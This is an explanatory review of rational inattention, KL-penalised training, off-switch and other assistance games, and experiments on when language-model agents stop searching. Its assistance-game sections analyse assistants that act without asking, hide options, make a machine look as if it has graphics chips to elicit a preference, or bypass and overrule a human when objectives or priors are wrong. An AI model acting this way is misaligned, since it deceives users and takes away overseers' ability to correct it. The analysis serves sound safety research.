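At λ ≈ 7.2, the agent approves 80% of valid invoices and 20% of invalid ones. Its record then looks exactly like that of an agent that pays nothing for attention but has only an 80% check to go by. The two agents differ when the stakes change. If all payoffs double, the inattentive agent looks more closely and gets 94% right, while the agent with the 80% check stays at 80%. (Economists study when choice data can reveal information costs, as in *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026).)

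In rational inattention, the agent also chooses its default. Gottwald and Braun show that the best default matches how often the agent takes each action, and that the average divergence then equals the mutual information between state and action. A computer can find the solution by repeatedly reweighting the current default and then replacing it with the resulting average action frequencies.

An agent that can choose its default is much more willing to stop looking. If 60% of invoices are valid and λ = 10, the best default is to approve 72% of the time, and the agent approves 87% of valid invoices and 48% of invalid ones. It approves everything without checking once more than 73% are valid, and rejects everything without checking if fewer than 27% are. This could also explain the forty rejected invoices in a row. The agent may have had the right objective and access to a perfect record, but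 found that reading the record took too much attention.

The exponential form depends on using Shannon's measure of information. *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026) uses another family of attention costs to derive a different rule, in which the weights depend on a power of the payoff. Under those costs, an action can have zero probability in some states, which the exponential formula rules out for any action with a positive default probability.

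### Who does the optimising?

Finding the best trade-off between payoff and effort takes effort too. If the agent also has to decide how much effort to spend on finding it, that decision raises the same problem, and so on without end. I. J. Good defined "type II" rationality as maximising expected payoff after subtracting the effort of deliberation. Russell and Subramanian reply that an agent that tries to choose the best computation for each decision often faces a harder problem than the decision itself.

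Russell and Subramanian stop the regress of deciding how to decide by moving the optimisation from the agent to its designer. The designer looks for a good program once, and the agent then runs it for many decisions without asking whether another program would be better. The designer's search also takes effort, and finding the best program may be impractical. Russell and Subramanian construct optimal programs only for a simple class of machines, with an automated mail-sorting facility as their example. For harder cases they propose a weaker standard, under which a program running on a machine that is faster by some constant factor must do as well as the best program on the original machine. Training a language model is also a search for a program in advance, but nothing guarantees that it finds the best one for the hardware.

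Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) show in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that an agent can follow the reweighting formula without solving an optimisation problem. The agent draws an option at random from its default policy and accepts it with a probability that depends on how far the option's payoff falls short of an aspiration level, usually the highest payoff possible. If it rejects the option, it draws again.

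For a valid invoice at λ = 10, the agent always accepts "approve" when it draws that option and accepts "reject" with probability e⁻¹, or about 37%. It takes an average of about 1.5 draws to decide and approves 73% of the time, which matches the formula. This is a form of satisficing, except that the agent sometimes accepts an option below its aspiration level.

Ortega and colleagues simulated the procedure with a million options whose payoffs ranged from 0 to 1, most of them low. Extra search brought smaller and smaller gains. They explain that search effort depends on the proportion of good options, not on their number. With these payoffs and λ = 0.1, the agent needs to inspect about 19 options on average to reach an average payoff of about 0.89.

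*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) concludes that such an agent does not reason about its own costs. Its planning stops early, and to an outside observer the agent appears to have optimised the trade-off. This avoids the regress, but it also means we can infer less about the agent from the formula. Ortega and colleagues note that for any policy, one can construct an objective that the policy maximises. A good fit to one set of choices is therefore weak evidence. The evidence would be stronger if the same value of λ also predicted what the agent does when the payoffs change.

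### Workload in an organisation

In rational inattention models, the decision maker's workload includes only information that ends up affecting the action. In *Modeling the Interacting Decision Maker with Bounded Rationality* (1981; published in a journal in 1982), the control engineers Boettcher and Levis also include all the processing between receiving information and acting. Their paper builds on Ho and Chu's team theory and takes its measures of information from the cybernetics of Ashby and Conant.

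Their decision maker is a well-trained person who repeats one kind of task. The person first assesses the situation and then selects a response, and has several procedures for each stage. The workload G is the sum of the entropies of all the variables in these procedures. It has four parts:

- *throughput*, the input information that reaches the output;
- *blockage*, the input information that does not;
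- *internal decision-making*, the uncertainty about which procedures the person will use;
- *coordination*, the dependence among all the variables.

If a task arrives every τ seconds and the person can process at most F bits per second, then G cannot exceed Fτ. Boettcher and Levis give figures for a small example in which each input carries 8.9 bits.

| Strategy | Throughput (bits) | Total workload (bits) | Error rate |
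|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 125.0 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 118.8 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 111.4 | 0.38 |

Most of the workload is coordination. Under rational inattention, the cost of the first strategy would be based on 1.4 bits, about a hundredth of what Boettcher and Levis count, so an "information cost" from one model can't simply be used in another.

Suppose the person can process 50 bits per second. The first strategy is feasible if tasks arrive at least 2.5 seconds apart. At 2.3 seconds, only the third is feasible on its own, but the person can make fewer errors by using the second for some of the tasks. Without a processing limit, the best strategy never requires such a mixture. Switching between strategies also adds to the workload. If tasks arrive less than about 2.2 seconds apart, no strategy is feasible and the person is overloaded.

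Boettcher and Levis (1982), in *On the Design of Information-Processing and Decisionmaking Organizations*, extend the model to teams and compare two ways for three people to run an air defence sector. In the parallel organisation, each person covers a third of the sector and shares information about targets that cross a boundary. In the hierarchical organisation, two people each cover half the sector, and a supervisor assigns the targets near the boundary.

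A team theorist would choose all three strategies together. Boettcher and Levis instead assume that each person chooses separately, so they calculate the share of possible strategy combinations that keep everyone within their limits and the team's errors below a ceiling. At one setting, the share is 51% for the hierarchy and 43% for the parallel organisation. The hierarchy can reach a lower error rate, but the parallel organisation can cope with faster arrivals. The share is only a rough guide to a real team's performance, since people don't choose their strategies at random.

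In this model, a colleague's ready-made assessment can reduce a person's workload, even though reading it is an extra step, because it may save them from switching between procedures. Only a decision maker with limited capacity benefits, as with the summary of the 400-page contract.

The model needs a value for F, and *Experimental Investigation of the Bounded Rationality Constraint* (Louvet, Casey and Levis, 1987) tested whether people have a stable limit. In the experiment, 21 people, mostly current or former MIT students, looked for the smallest of four or seven ratios, shown on a screen two at a time. They had between 0.75 and 3.5 seconds per comparison. Performance was usually steady when there was plenty of time and fell sharply when there was too little. The threshold averaged 2.2 seconds per comparison and ranged from about 1 to 4.5 seconds across individuals.

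The method would have found a threshold in any S-shaped curve, so finding one for every person proves little. The similarity between the average thresholds with four ratios (2.19 seconds) and seven (2.23 seconds) is more informative, but these are two versions of one task. The experiment also measured time, so converting the results into bits per second requires calculating the workload of each comparison.

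### Specialists and coordinators

Gottwald and Braun apply the reweighting formula to systems of agents in which some agents act and others choose the default policy an acting agent starts from. The acting agents can then specialise. A specialist faces fewer kinds of case, so its default is closer to the right action and it needs less processing to get there.

For example, suppose half of the company's invoices come from suppliers whose invoices are valid 90% of the time, and half from suppliers whose invoices are valid 10% of the time. At λ = 10, a single agent that starts every invoice from the same even default averages a payoff of 1.2 per invoice after information costs. If simple software sorts the invoices by supplier for free, one specialist can approve everything it gets and the other can reject everything, for an average payoff of 4 per invoice with no processing by either specialist.

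But somebody has to sort the invoices, and if that were an agent that also paid 10 per unit of information, perfect sorting would cost it 6.9 per invoice, more than the specialists earn. Specialisation is therefore worthwhile only when coordination is cheap enough. Gottwald and Braun compared many arrangements by computer, under a wide range of payoffs and processing limits, and found that hierarchies with specialists at the bottom and coordinators above them generally did best. The agents in these calculations follow the formula exactly, so the result shows what limited agents could achieve but doesn't predict how a group of language models will behave.

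### Penalised training has the same solution

The reweighting formula also appears in language model training. Developers often train a model to earn a high reward while penalising it for departing from a *reference model*, usually a copy saved before this stage of training. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' policies. This penalty helps stop the model from drifting into text that scores well only because the reward is flawed. Ideally, training produces the reference model's policy with each response's probability reweighted by exp(reward / λ).

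The same mathematics describes a language model trained in this way and a bounded agent with information cost λ, but λ has a different meaning for the language model. The developer chooses it, whereas F in Boettcher and Levis's model is a limit that an experimenter can try to measure. If the reference model approves half of all invoices, a developer who sets λ to 10 would ideally get a model that approves 73% of valid ones. Setting λ to 5 would raise this to 88%, with the same network on the same hardware. The model does the same amount of computation for each token, however far its policy is from the reference.

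The penalty also can't make up for missing information. The formula gives a response a higher probability if it earns a higher reward in that situation, so the model can follow the formula only if it can tell a valid invoice from an invalid one. If it can't, lowering λ won't help. Training may also stop well short of the ideal solution, and the reward is at best an approximation of what the developer wanted.

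After training, operators can change the probabilities again by setting the *temperature*, which controls how random a language model's output is. If the decision depends on a single token, halving the temperature raises a 73% chance of approval to 88%, as halving λ does when the default is even. An outsider who sees valid invoices approved 88% of the time can't tell from this figure whether attention took little effort, the training penalty was small or the temperature was low.

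### Rational inattention and transformer attention

In *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention*, Nguyen and Zhu (2026) look for the formula inside the model. Most language models are *transformers*, networks built from many units called attention heads. For each new token, a head gives every earlier token i a score sᵢ and converts the scores into weights αᵢ, which are proportional to exp(sᵢ/τ) and add up to 1. It then uses these weights to average information from the earlier tokens.

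Nguyen and Zhu prove that the weights are the only solution to the problem of maximising

Σᵢ αᵢ sᵢ − τ Σᵢ αᵢ ln αᵢ

This matches the reweighting formula, with an even default over the earlier tokens and τ in place of λ. They conclude that attention in a transformer solves a rational-inattention problem, and suggest this may explain why language models are sometimes irrational in human-like ways.

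The proof is correct, but it shows very little about how a language model decides. Any set of positive weights solves a problem of this form if the scores are chosen to fit. Rational inattention also requires an uncertain state and a penalty for learning about it, and neither appears in the problem that the attention weights solve. The network learns to compute the score, which need not correspond to a payoff. The size of the attention head determines τ, which is 8 in both of the small models tested, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-125M.

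A rationally inattentive agent saves effort by not looking closely, but a standard attention head also lacks this saving, because it computes a score for every earlier token before it assigns any weights. The weights also differ from probabilities of acting. If two tokens have scores of 8 and 0, the head gives them weights of 73% and 27%, the same figures as in the invoice example. The head blends information from both tokens in these proportions every time, while the invoice agent approves some valid invoices and rejects others.

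The formula also follows from premises that don't involve costly information. *Emergence of the transformer architecture as the score of entropic laws* (2026) derives the same attention weights from Luce's choice axiom, under which the relative probability of choosing one option over another does not depend on what other options are available.

Nguyen and Zhu's experiments test a measure of how far an attacker could change a model's output, so they don't show whether either model trades payoff against attention. The measure includes an index of how "rational" each attention head is, which is close to its ideal value of zero when one token's score far exceeds the rest. A head that put nearly all its weight on an irrelevant line of a contract instead of the warning about the supplier would therefore count as close to fully rational. Nguyen and Zhu acknowledge that the link between concentrated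 attention and good reasoning needs further empirical study.

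## Models of a human and an AI assistant who know different things

Models of costly attention assume the agent knows the payoff, but an AI assistant is often unsure of it because people rarely manage to write down everything they want. In an *assistance game*, a human and an AI assistant share a payoff that depends on a parameter θ, which only the human observes. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced these games in 2016 under the name *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*.

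Suppose a supplier has sent a disputed invoice. The company's owner knows whether she would rather pay it to keep the supplier or refuse it, but her AI assistant doesn't. The two share a payoff, which they can raise if she acts in ways that reveal her preference and the assistant watches or asks. Both therefore have a reason to do so without a separate rule.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to work out when an assistant would let a human switch it off. The assistant is considering one action, worth U to the human. It can act at once, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the assistant off, which yields 0. The human knows U, but the assistant has only probabilities for its possible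 values.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the owner wants the invoice paid, in which case paying is worth +10, and a 40% chance that she doesn't, in which case it is worth −10. Paying at once has an expected payoff of 2. If the assistant waits and the owner is rational, she allows the payment only when it is worth +10, so waiting has an expected payoff of 6. Waiting is at least as good as the alternatives because her decision in effect gives the assistant information about U without any loss, and such information never lowers an ideal agent's expected payoff. Waiting is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks the action could be either good or bad.

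The argument holds only if the human's decision depends on U. If the owner allowed 70% of payments at random, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and the assistant would do better to pay at once.

Real people are somewhere between these two cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a *noisily rational* human, who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/λ)). This is the reweighting formula for costly attention, with an even default between allowing and refusing. At λ = 10, the owner makes the right decision 73% of the time, and waiting is worth 3.3, still more than the 2 from paying at once. But if the assistant were 90% sure that she wanted the invoice paid, paying at once would be worth 8 and waiting only 6.3. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the assistant should wait exactly when the human is more likely to be right than the assistant's own best guess. For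 example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

For a Gaussian belief with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the gain from waiting over the better of the other two options:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how steeply the human's probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the event that the human overrules the assistant's best guess. The first term is what the assistant gains by waiting for an informative human, and the second is what it would lose if the human's interventions were random.

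A designer might try to encourage waiting by making the assistant less confident than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes the assistant wait more but achieve less for the human, and that the loss grows with the number of available actions. They also point out that the human is the assistant's only source of information in the game. With another source, the assistant might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

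### When the assistant has private information

In the original game, the human knows everything that the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The human and the assistant each receive a private observation of the state and then have the same choices as before. They share a payoff that depends on the state and on whether the action goes ahead. Both know the rules and the probabilities, and asking does not reduce the payoff.

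In the smallest example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Operating system | Payoff from running legacy code | Payoff from running modern code |
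|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. She refuses on version 1.0, because running the code would be worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, because it would be worth +2. The expected payoff is 1.

The best pair of policies yields 1.75. The assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits for the human's decision when the code is modern. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The improvement comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, worth +3, which she used to block because she could not rule out a crash. Running legacy code on version 2.0 loses 1, but she would have approved it anyway.

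An assistant that shares the payoff of a perfectly rational human can still do better by sometimes not asking. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant's observation is a garbling of the human's, there is a best pair of policies in which the assistant always asks. If the human's observation is a garbling of the assistant's, there is a best pair in which the assistant never asks.

### More information, less deference

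Garber and colleagues show that an assistant does not always defer more as the human learns more, although extra information never lowers the best joint payoff. The payoff result extends Blackwell's theorem to two players with a shared payoff. Here, one arrangement of the players' observations is more informative than another if adding noise to each player's observation, either separately or using shared randomness, turns the first into the second.

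In a variant of the file example, the code is of type A or B and the operating system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, all equally likely. Type A is worth +1, −2 and +3 on the three versions, and type B is worth −5, +3 and +3. If the human sees only the first digit of the version, she refuses on both 1.0 and 1.1, the assistant always waits, and the expected payoff is 1.

If the human sees the full version number, she starts approving code on version 1.1. Asking her about type A code then no longer prevents the loss of 2, but it still blocks the gain of 1 on version 1.0. The assistant therefore runs type A code without asking, and the payoff rises to 4/3. If it kept asking every time, the payoff would be only 7/6.

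Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less. In another example, an assistant that can tell whether a program has "few", "some" or "many" bugs waits before trying to fix them if there are "few" or "some". If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it waits only when there are "few".

Messages can have an even larger effect. In one game that Garber and colleagues construct, the assistant can make three different observations, two of which are rare and together occur, say, 2% of the time.

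| Messages the assistant can choose from | Best expected payoff | How often the assistant waits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | Always |
| Two | 9.75 | 2% of the time |
| Three | 10.25 | It can always wait |

With two messages available, the assistant acts alone when it makes the common observation and uses the messages to tell the human which of the rare observations it has made. With three, it can tell her everything it knows, so she can make every decision. A developer who measured safety by the share of decisions that reach a human would see that share fall sharply and then recover fully as messages were added, while the payoff rose throughout.

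### Reading a question as a warning

If the assistant waits only when the code is modern, the human can infer from its waiting that the code is modern, but she might not. Garber and colleagues also study a person who decides from her own observation alone. In the file example, the assistant should still run legacy code without asking her. But giving such a person more information can now lower the joint payoff, much as it does for two team members who each respond to their signals as if they were alone.

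*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives an example in which a difference in knowledge makes an assistant stop asking its operator. A warehouse robot proposes a fast retrieval from a high shelf, which is worth +430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged. Only the robot can see whether the shelf is damaged, and the operator puts the probability of damage at 30%. Her expected payoff is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so she would let the robot go ahead. Asking her subtracts 100 from the payoff.

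If the operator and the robot both understand that the robot asks only when it has found damage, she stops it whenever it asks. If she doesn't treat the question as evidence of damage, she approves anyway. The robot can predict this, so it brings down the stack without bothering to ask. Tong shows that repetition can correct this failure, either because the operator learns from accidents or because the robot keeps asking until she takes notice.

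A robot can also infer too little from what the human does. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build a shape that only the human knows. At one point, the only good move for the human's shape is to put a block at the side. That move is also good for the only other shape the robot considers, but another move would be equally good for that shape.

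Suppose the robot gives the human's shape a probability of 25%. If it assumes she moves as she would when working alone, a block at the side raises the probability to only 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 × ½) = 40%, and the robot builds the other shape. Her other move doesn't help either. If the robot's starting probability is below one third, she can't correct it in time. A robot that takes her move as a deliberate hint gets the shape right from any starting belief. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning finds the best policies for a class of games in which the human can single out any goal with one action.

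### Why an assistant might limit what the human sees

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to games with many steps, which it models as Dec-POMDPs. An action *interferes* with the human's observations if some other action would have the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward but give her a more informative signal.

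Often the best assistant shows the human more. In one example, it installs software on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation fails half the time. Running an experiment is then worth +1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. The human does best to skip the experiment if she has no log, but with a log she can run it only when the software works and get 0.5 on average, so the best assistant turns logging on. Emmons and colleagues prove that interfering actions are never necessary if the assistant has no private information and the human follows her best policy.

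They identify three reasons for an assistant to interfere.

The first is to pass on private information. A human asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software, and it can only hide entries from the list. If two of six versions are compatible and she picks at random from the full list, she gets a compatible one a third of the time, so the assistant should hide the four incompatible versions.

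Hiding an entry, considered alone, removes information, but a person who knows the assistant's policy can tell from the shortened list exactly which versions work. Emmons and colleagues therefore distinguish interference by an action from interference by a policy, and prove that there is always a best pair of policies in which the assistant's policy doesn't interfere. The assistant doesn't need to hide entries if it can tell the person which versions work, although Emmons and colleagues note that messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

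The second reason for the assistant to interfere with what the human observes is to find out what she wants. For example, a user may be choosing between two computers that both use ordinary processors, and the assistant makes one look as if it has graphics chips. Her choice reveals a preference that the assistant can use when it later schedules jobs for her. Both the assistant's action and its policy count as interference in this case.

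It makes sense only if she picks whatever looks best at the moment. She could use her choice between the two real machines as a code for her preference, but she and the assistant would have to agree on the code in advance. If both could send messages, the assistant could ask her what she prefers. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities. But a user who believed what the screen showed would have been misled.

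The third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose the human has to choose between two command options, one worth 0 and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual page shows which is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. A noisily rational human with λ = 1 averages 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because she sometimes learns from the manual that only 1 is at stake, and she then picks the wrong option 27% of the time.

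The model has no penalty for long documents, so it doesn't show that people cope better with short ones. The manual is also sometimes better than the summary. At λ = 10, the human averages 2.60 with the manual and 2.39 with the summary. Emmons and colleagues prove only that, for any level of noise, there is some game in which interference helps.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a human choosing among five products, each worth the sum of one attribute she sees and one she doesn't. The assistant can see some of the hidden attributes and can remove products from her view. When she chooses almost at random, it should remove four of the five, which makes the choice for her. When she chooses more carefully, removing too many keeps her from using what she knows. An assistant with no private information gains nothing by removing any. A formula determines the simulated human's choices, and they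 leave tests with people for future work.

### If the assistant does not share the payoff

All these games assume that the assistant's objective is the human's payoff, but training may produce a system that pursues something else. Suppose the invoice assistant gets 10 for every payment, whatever the owner wants. Paying at once is then worth 10 to it, while waiting is worth 6 on average if she allows 60% of payments. It does better to bypass her, and uncertainty about her wishes no longer gives it a reason to wait.

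| Result | If the assistant has a different payoff | If the human does not know the assistant's policy |
|---|---|---|
| An uncertain assistant waits for a rational, fully informed human | It may gain by bypassing her | Still holds, because she already knows what the action is worth |
| An assistant with private information sometimes acts without asking | It may do so against her interests | Still holds in the file example |
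| More information never lowers the best joint payoff | There may be no joint payoff to compare | Can fail when the extra information goes to her |
| Hiding options can help the human choose | It can hide the options she would prefer | Still holds for the software list, which she can take at face value |

*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Ryan Carey's objection that an assistant that shares the human's payoff may still resist correction if its prior about the human's values or rationality is wrong. In the invoice example, an assistant that is wrongly 95% sure of the owner's wishes will overrule an owner who is right 90% of the time. The assistant also would not wait for the owner if her time were worth more than the gain from waiting, which was 4 for a rational owner in the first example.

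Information can also be harmful when a third party has different interests. In an example from *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), an AI knows whether a defender is strong or weak, but an attacker doesn't. If the defender is strong, the AI has an incentive to say so, because the attacker then stays away. The attacker therefore takes silence as a sign of weakness, and the defender is worse off on average than without the AI.

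Garber and colleagues respond to doubts about their assumptions by arguing that the results are surprising even in an ideal case, so designers should take great care in less ideal ones. This is a good defence of the negative results. If an assistant with exactly the right objective sometimes has reason to act alone or hide something, getting the objective right won't remove that behaviour. But the response doesn't support the reassuring results, such as the argument that uncertainty leads to deference, which can fail as soon as the objectives differ. The ideal case also gives the best payoff but not necessarily the most waiting. An assistant with the wrong objective might wait more often than the ideal one, for example because it doesn't care whether it acts.

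Garber and colleagues add that the payoff in a model may leave out some of what people care about. An assistant that maximises that payoff by avoiding shutdown could then be doing the wrong thing by the human's own standards.

Some recent proposals rely less on the assistant's uncertainty about what the human wants. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts the partially observable game and gives the assistant a few separate utilities, including a penalty for first moves that permanently remove options. *The Oversight Game* (2025) leaves preferences aside and studies when to use a limited amount of human oversight.

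Other researchers are trying to solve assistance games in practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives methods for both sides to learn nearly optimal policies over repeated rounds, with guarantees that hold when the human also follows the method. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains an assistant for a building task alongside a fixed model of a human. A standard reinforcement learning method produced an assistant that didn't help the simulated human at all, so the researchers trained theirs to predict the human's goal and next actions and to plan with those predictions. How well the assistant would help a real person depends on how closely that person resembles the model.

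## Experiments on single agents that gather information

In an assistance game, the human is the assistant's source of information. An agent that works alone has other sources, such as searches, databases and tests, and has to decide when more information is worth gathering. Economists know the best policy for some of these problems, so researchers can compare the behavior of language-model agents with it.

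### Weitzman's search rule

Suppose the company's agent has to choose one supplier from a list. Each supplier is worth between 0 and 100 to the company, with every value equally likely. Inspecting a supplier costs 8 and is the only way to learn its value. The agent can inspect as many suppliers as it likes and then choose any it has inspected.

The economist Martin Weitzman published the best policy in 1979, in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. It gives each uninspected option a *reservation value* z. If the best option found so far is worth exactly z, then the expected gain from one more inspection equals its cost:

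E[ max(X − z, 0) ] = inspection cost

X is the option's unknown value. For a supplier in the example, the chance that X exceeds z is (100 − z)/100, and when it does, the average excess is (100 − z)/2, so the left side is (100 − z)²/200. Setting this equal to 8 gives z = 60.

The agent inspects the option with the highest reservation value first and stops when the best option found is worth at least as much as every remaining reservation value. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, describe this as a fixed inspection order with a stopping point that depends on what the agent finds. In the example, the agent takes the first supplier worth 60 or more. With a long list, this takes 2.5 inspections on average and finds a supplier worth 80, for a net payoff of 80 − 20 = 60. (The aspiration level of €920 for office supplies comes from the same equation.)

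The best order for inspecting options can differ from the order of their average values. Suppose one supplier has a 10% chance of being worth 200 and is otherwise worth nothing. Its average value is only 20, compared with 50 for an ordinary supplier, but its reservation value is 120, so the agent should inspect it first. If the only other option is one ordinary supplier, this order has an expected payoff of 49.8, compared with 49 for the reverse order, because the agent can skip the second inspection if the first supplier turns out to be worth 200.

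The rule assumes that the agent knows the odds for each option, that the options are independent, and that it can go back to any option it has inspected. A real agent usually has to estimate the odds. It may search badly because it misjudges the evidence, judges it correctly but doesn't act on that judgment, or ignores the price. A final score alone can't show which of these happened.

### An agent that inspected everything

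Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, built 3,300 simulated tasks from mathematical problems whose reference results they could compute. A language model turned each problem into a business scenario with tools, so the agent saw only what its tool calls returned. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, on 2,200 tasks about inventory, delivery routes and bargaining, and compared it with the same model before training.

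One test task had 14 candidates, each with its own inspection charge. After two cheap inspections, the untrained model had found the candidate it eventually chose, which was worth 93.29. It then inspected all the others in case one was better, paying 134 in total and ending with a net value of −40.71. The trained model chose the same candidate but stopped after eight inspections, paying 27 and ending with a net value of 66.29.

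Inspecting the six candidates that the trained model skipped would have cost 107 in total, or about 18 each. Shen and colleagues do not report how likely each value was in this task. If values had been uniform from 0 to 100, as in the supplier example, an agent that already had 93.29 could have expected to gain only about 0.23 from another inspection, before subtracting its cost. Under that assumption, the trained model probably also inspected too many candidates.

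This pair is only an example, and Shen and colleagues say it does not measure how common the failure is. Across 100 search tasks, training raised the average score only from 0.310 to 0.376. On this scale, 0 is the result of inspecting everything and 1 is the best choice with hindsight, which no agent could reach consistently. In 100 other tasks, where the agent revealed options one at a time and could not go back to one it had passed, training raised the score from 0.350 to 0.767. Neither kind of task was in the training set. The model may have learned more about when to commit to an option than about the value of inspecting one, but the two scales have different ceilings, and the results come from one training run and one evaluation seed.

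The untrained model could also stop gathering information too early. In a stock-buying task, it wrote that it needed to check the items' true profits, but it checked only four of the eight items before it started buying. It scored 0, while the trained model checked all eight and scored 1.

The untrained model's losses came mostly from having to carry out a plan over many steps, and only a small part came from missing information. On five types of optimisation problem, it scored 0.962 when the whole problem was in the prompt and it could use Python. It scored 0.231 when it had to act step by step with all the numbers supplied, and 0.204 when it also had to find the numbers. Training raised these scores to 0.992, 0.875 and 0.815.

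### Agents that recognise a useless source and keep using it

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured agents' judgments separately from their actions. The agents used tools to search a collection of ten Wikipedia paragraphs and answer questions that required facts from two of them. Each agent had eight actions, including its final answer.

The researchers made the source fail by replacing results with paragraphs from other questions. In some runs, they replaced every result. In others, the source recovered after one, two or three failures, failed from the third result onwards, or worked throughout. It was therefore a bad policy either to quit at the first useless result or never to quit.

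To record an agent's judgment, the researchers copied the conversation after each result, asked in the copy whether that result was useful, and discarded the copy. The agent itself never saw the question. They tested seven agents:

- Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which are open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters;
- Search-R1, a model that other researchers had trained to use a search engine;
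- Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, two commercial models from Anthropic.

Most agents had 300 test questions, and Claude Sonnet 5 had 100.

Wherever the researchers recorded judgments, the agents called a failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time. Most also recognised useful results. But the agents rarely stopped gathering information. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless on 284 questions, and without help it answered only one of these. When the software forced it to answer at that point, it answered 114 of them correctly, using what it remembered from training.

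An unaided agent had some reason to continue, because the basic prompt did not mention the limit of eight actions or say that an unanswered question counted as wrong, and searching carried no penalty. But Zhang and colleagues also asked three of the smaller models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered at once. At 595 decision points on failing sources, Llama-3.1-8B estimated that answering at once was more likely to succeed, yet it answered at only 32 of them. In an exploratory comparison, the three models succeeded 15–17% of the time when they answered after five useless results, and at most 7% of the time when they carried on.

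### Permission, a budget, a stated rule and an enforced rule

If the agents lacked some piece of information, supplying it should have made them stop at the right time. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared five conditions:

- *Unaided*: the agent received the basic prompt.
- *Permitted*: the prompt added that the agent could answer from its own knowledge.
- *Told the budget*: the prompt also stated the limit and the penalty for not answering, and a counter showed the remaining actions.
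- *Told the rule*: the prompt gave permission and told the agent to answer after five useless results in a row.
- *Enforced rule*: the software took away the search tools once the agent had judged five results in a row useless.

Success rates don't show why an agent stopped, because an agent that waits for the deadline can score as well as one that responds to evidence. The researchers therefore compared two groups of decisions made at the same step. In the first group, the agent had judged every result so far useless. In the second, it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. The *contrast* is the probability of answering in the first group minus the probability in the second. It is positive if an agent stops because useless results have accumulated, and zero if it stops at a fixed time. A negative contrast means the agent answers more often when it has already found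 something useful.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the six patterns of failure and recovery, with the contrast in brackets.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 19% (−0.11) | 26% (−0.02) | 45% (−0.06) | 51% (−0.07) |
| Permitted | 21% (−0.16) | 27% (−0.19) | 42% (−0.32) | 52% (+0.01) |
| Told the budget | 33% (−0.18) | 31% (−0.10) | 46% (−0.20) | 58% (0.00) |
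| Told the rule | 21% (−0.31) | 27% (+0.09) | 44% (−0.18) | 53% (+0.08) |
| Enforced rule | 24% (+0.33) | 33% (+0.37) | 47% (+0.33) | 57% (+0.33) |

Permission made Qwen3-8B stop earlier, but the model also gave up on sources that were about to recover. When a source would have recovered after three failures, the model answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result.

The budget raised success for every model in the table, sometimes more than the enforced rule did. But on a failing source, the three smaller models mostly didn't answer until their last action. When the researchers doubled the limit to sixteen actions, these models typically waited until the sixteenth, making about twice as many tool calls on a failing source without getting more answers right.

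Telling the models the rule had little effect. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it in part, while the other two often answered early regardless of their own judgments. In another condition, the software showed the three smaller models a running count of their useless results, but they still didn't use the count to decide when to stop.

The enforced rule raised success for all four models, and doubling the limit did not change when they typically answered. These results are better evidence for the rule than its positive contrast, which exists by design and so does not show that the rule works. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most, with success rising from 50% to 60% overall and from 0% to 38% when the source never recovered. The main results held on 300 new questions and on 292 fact-checking claims.

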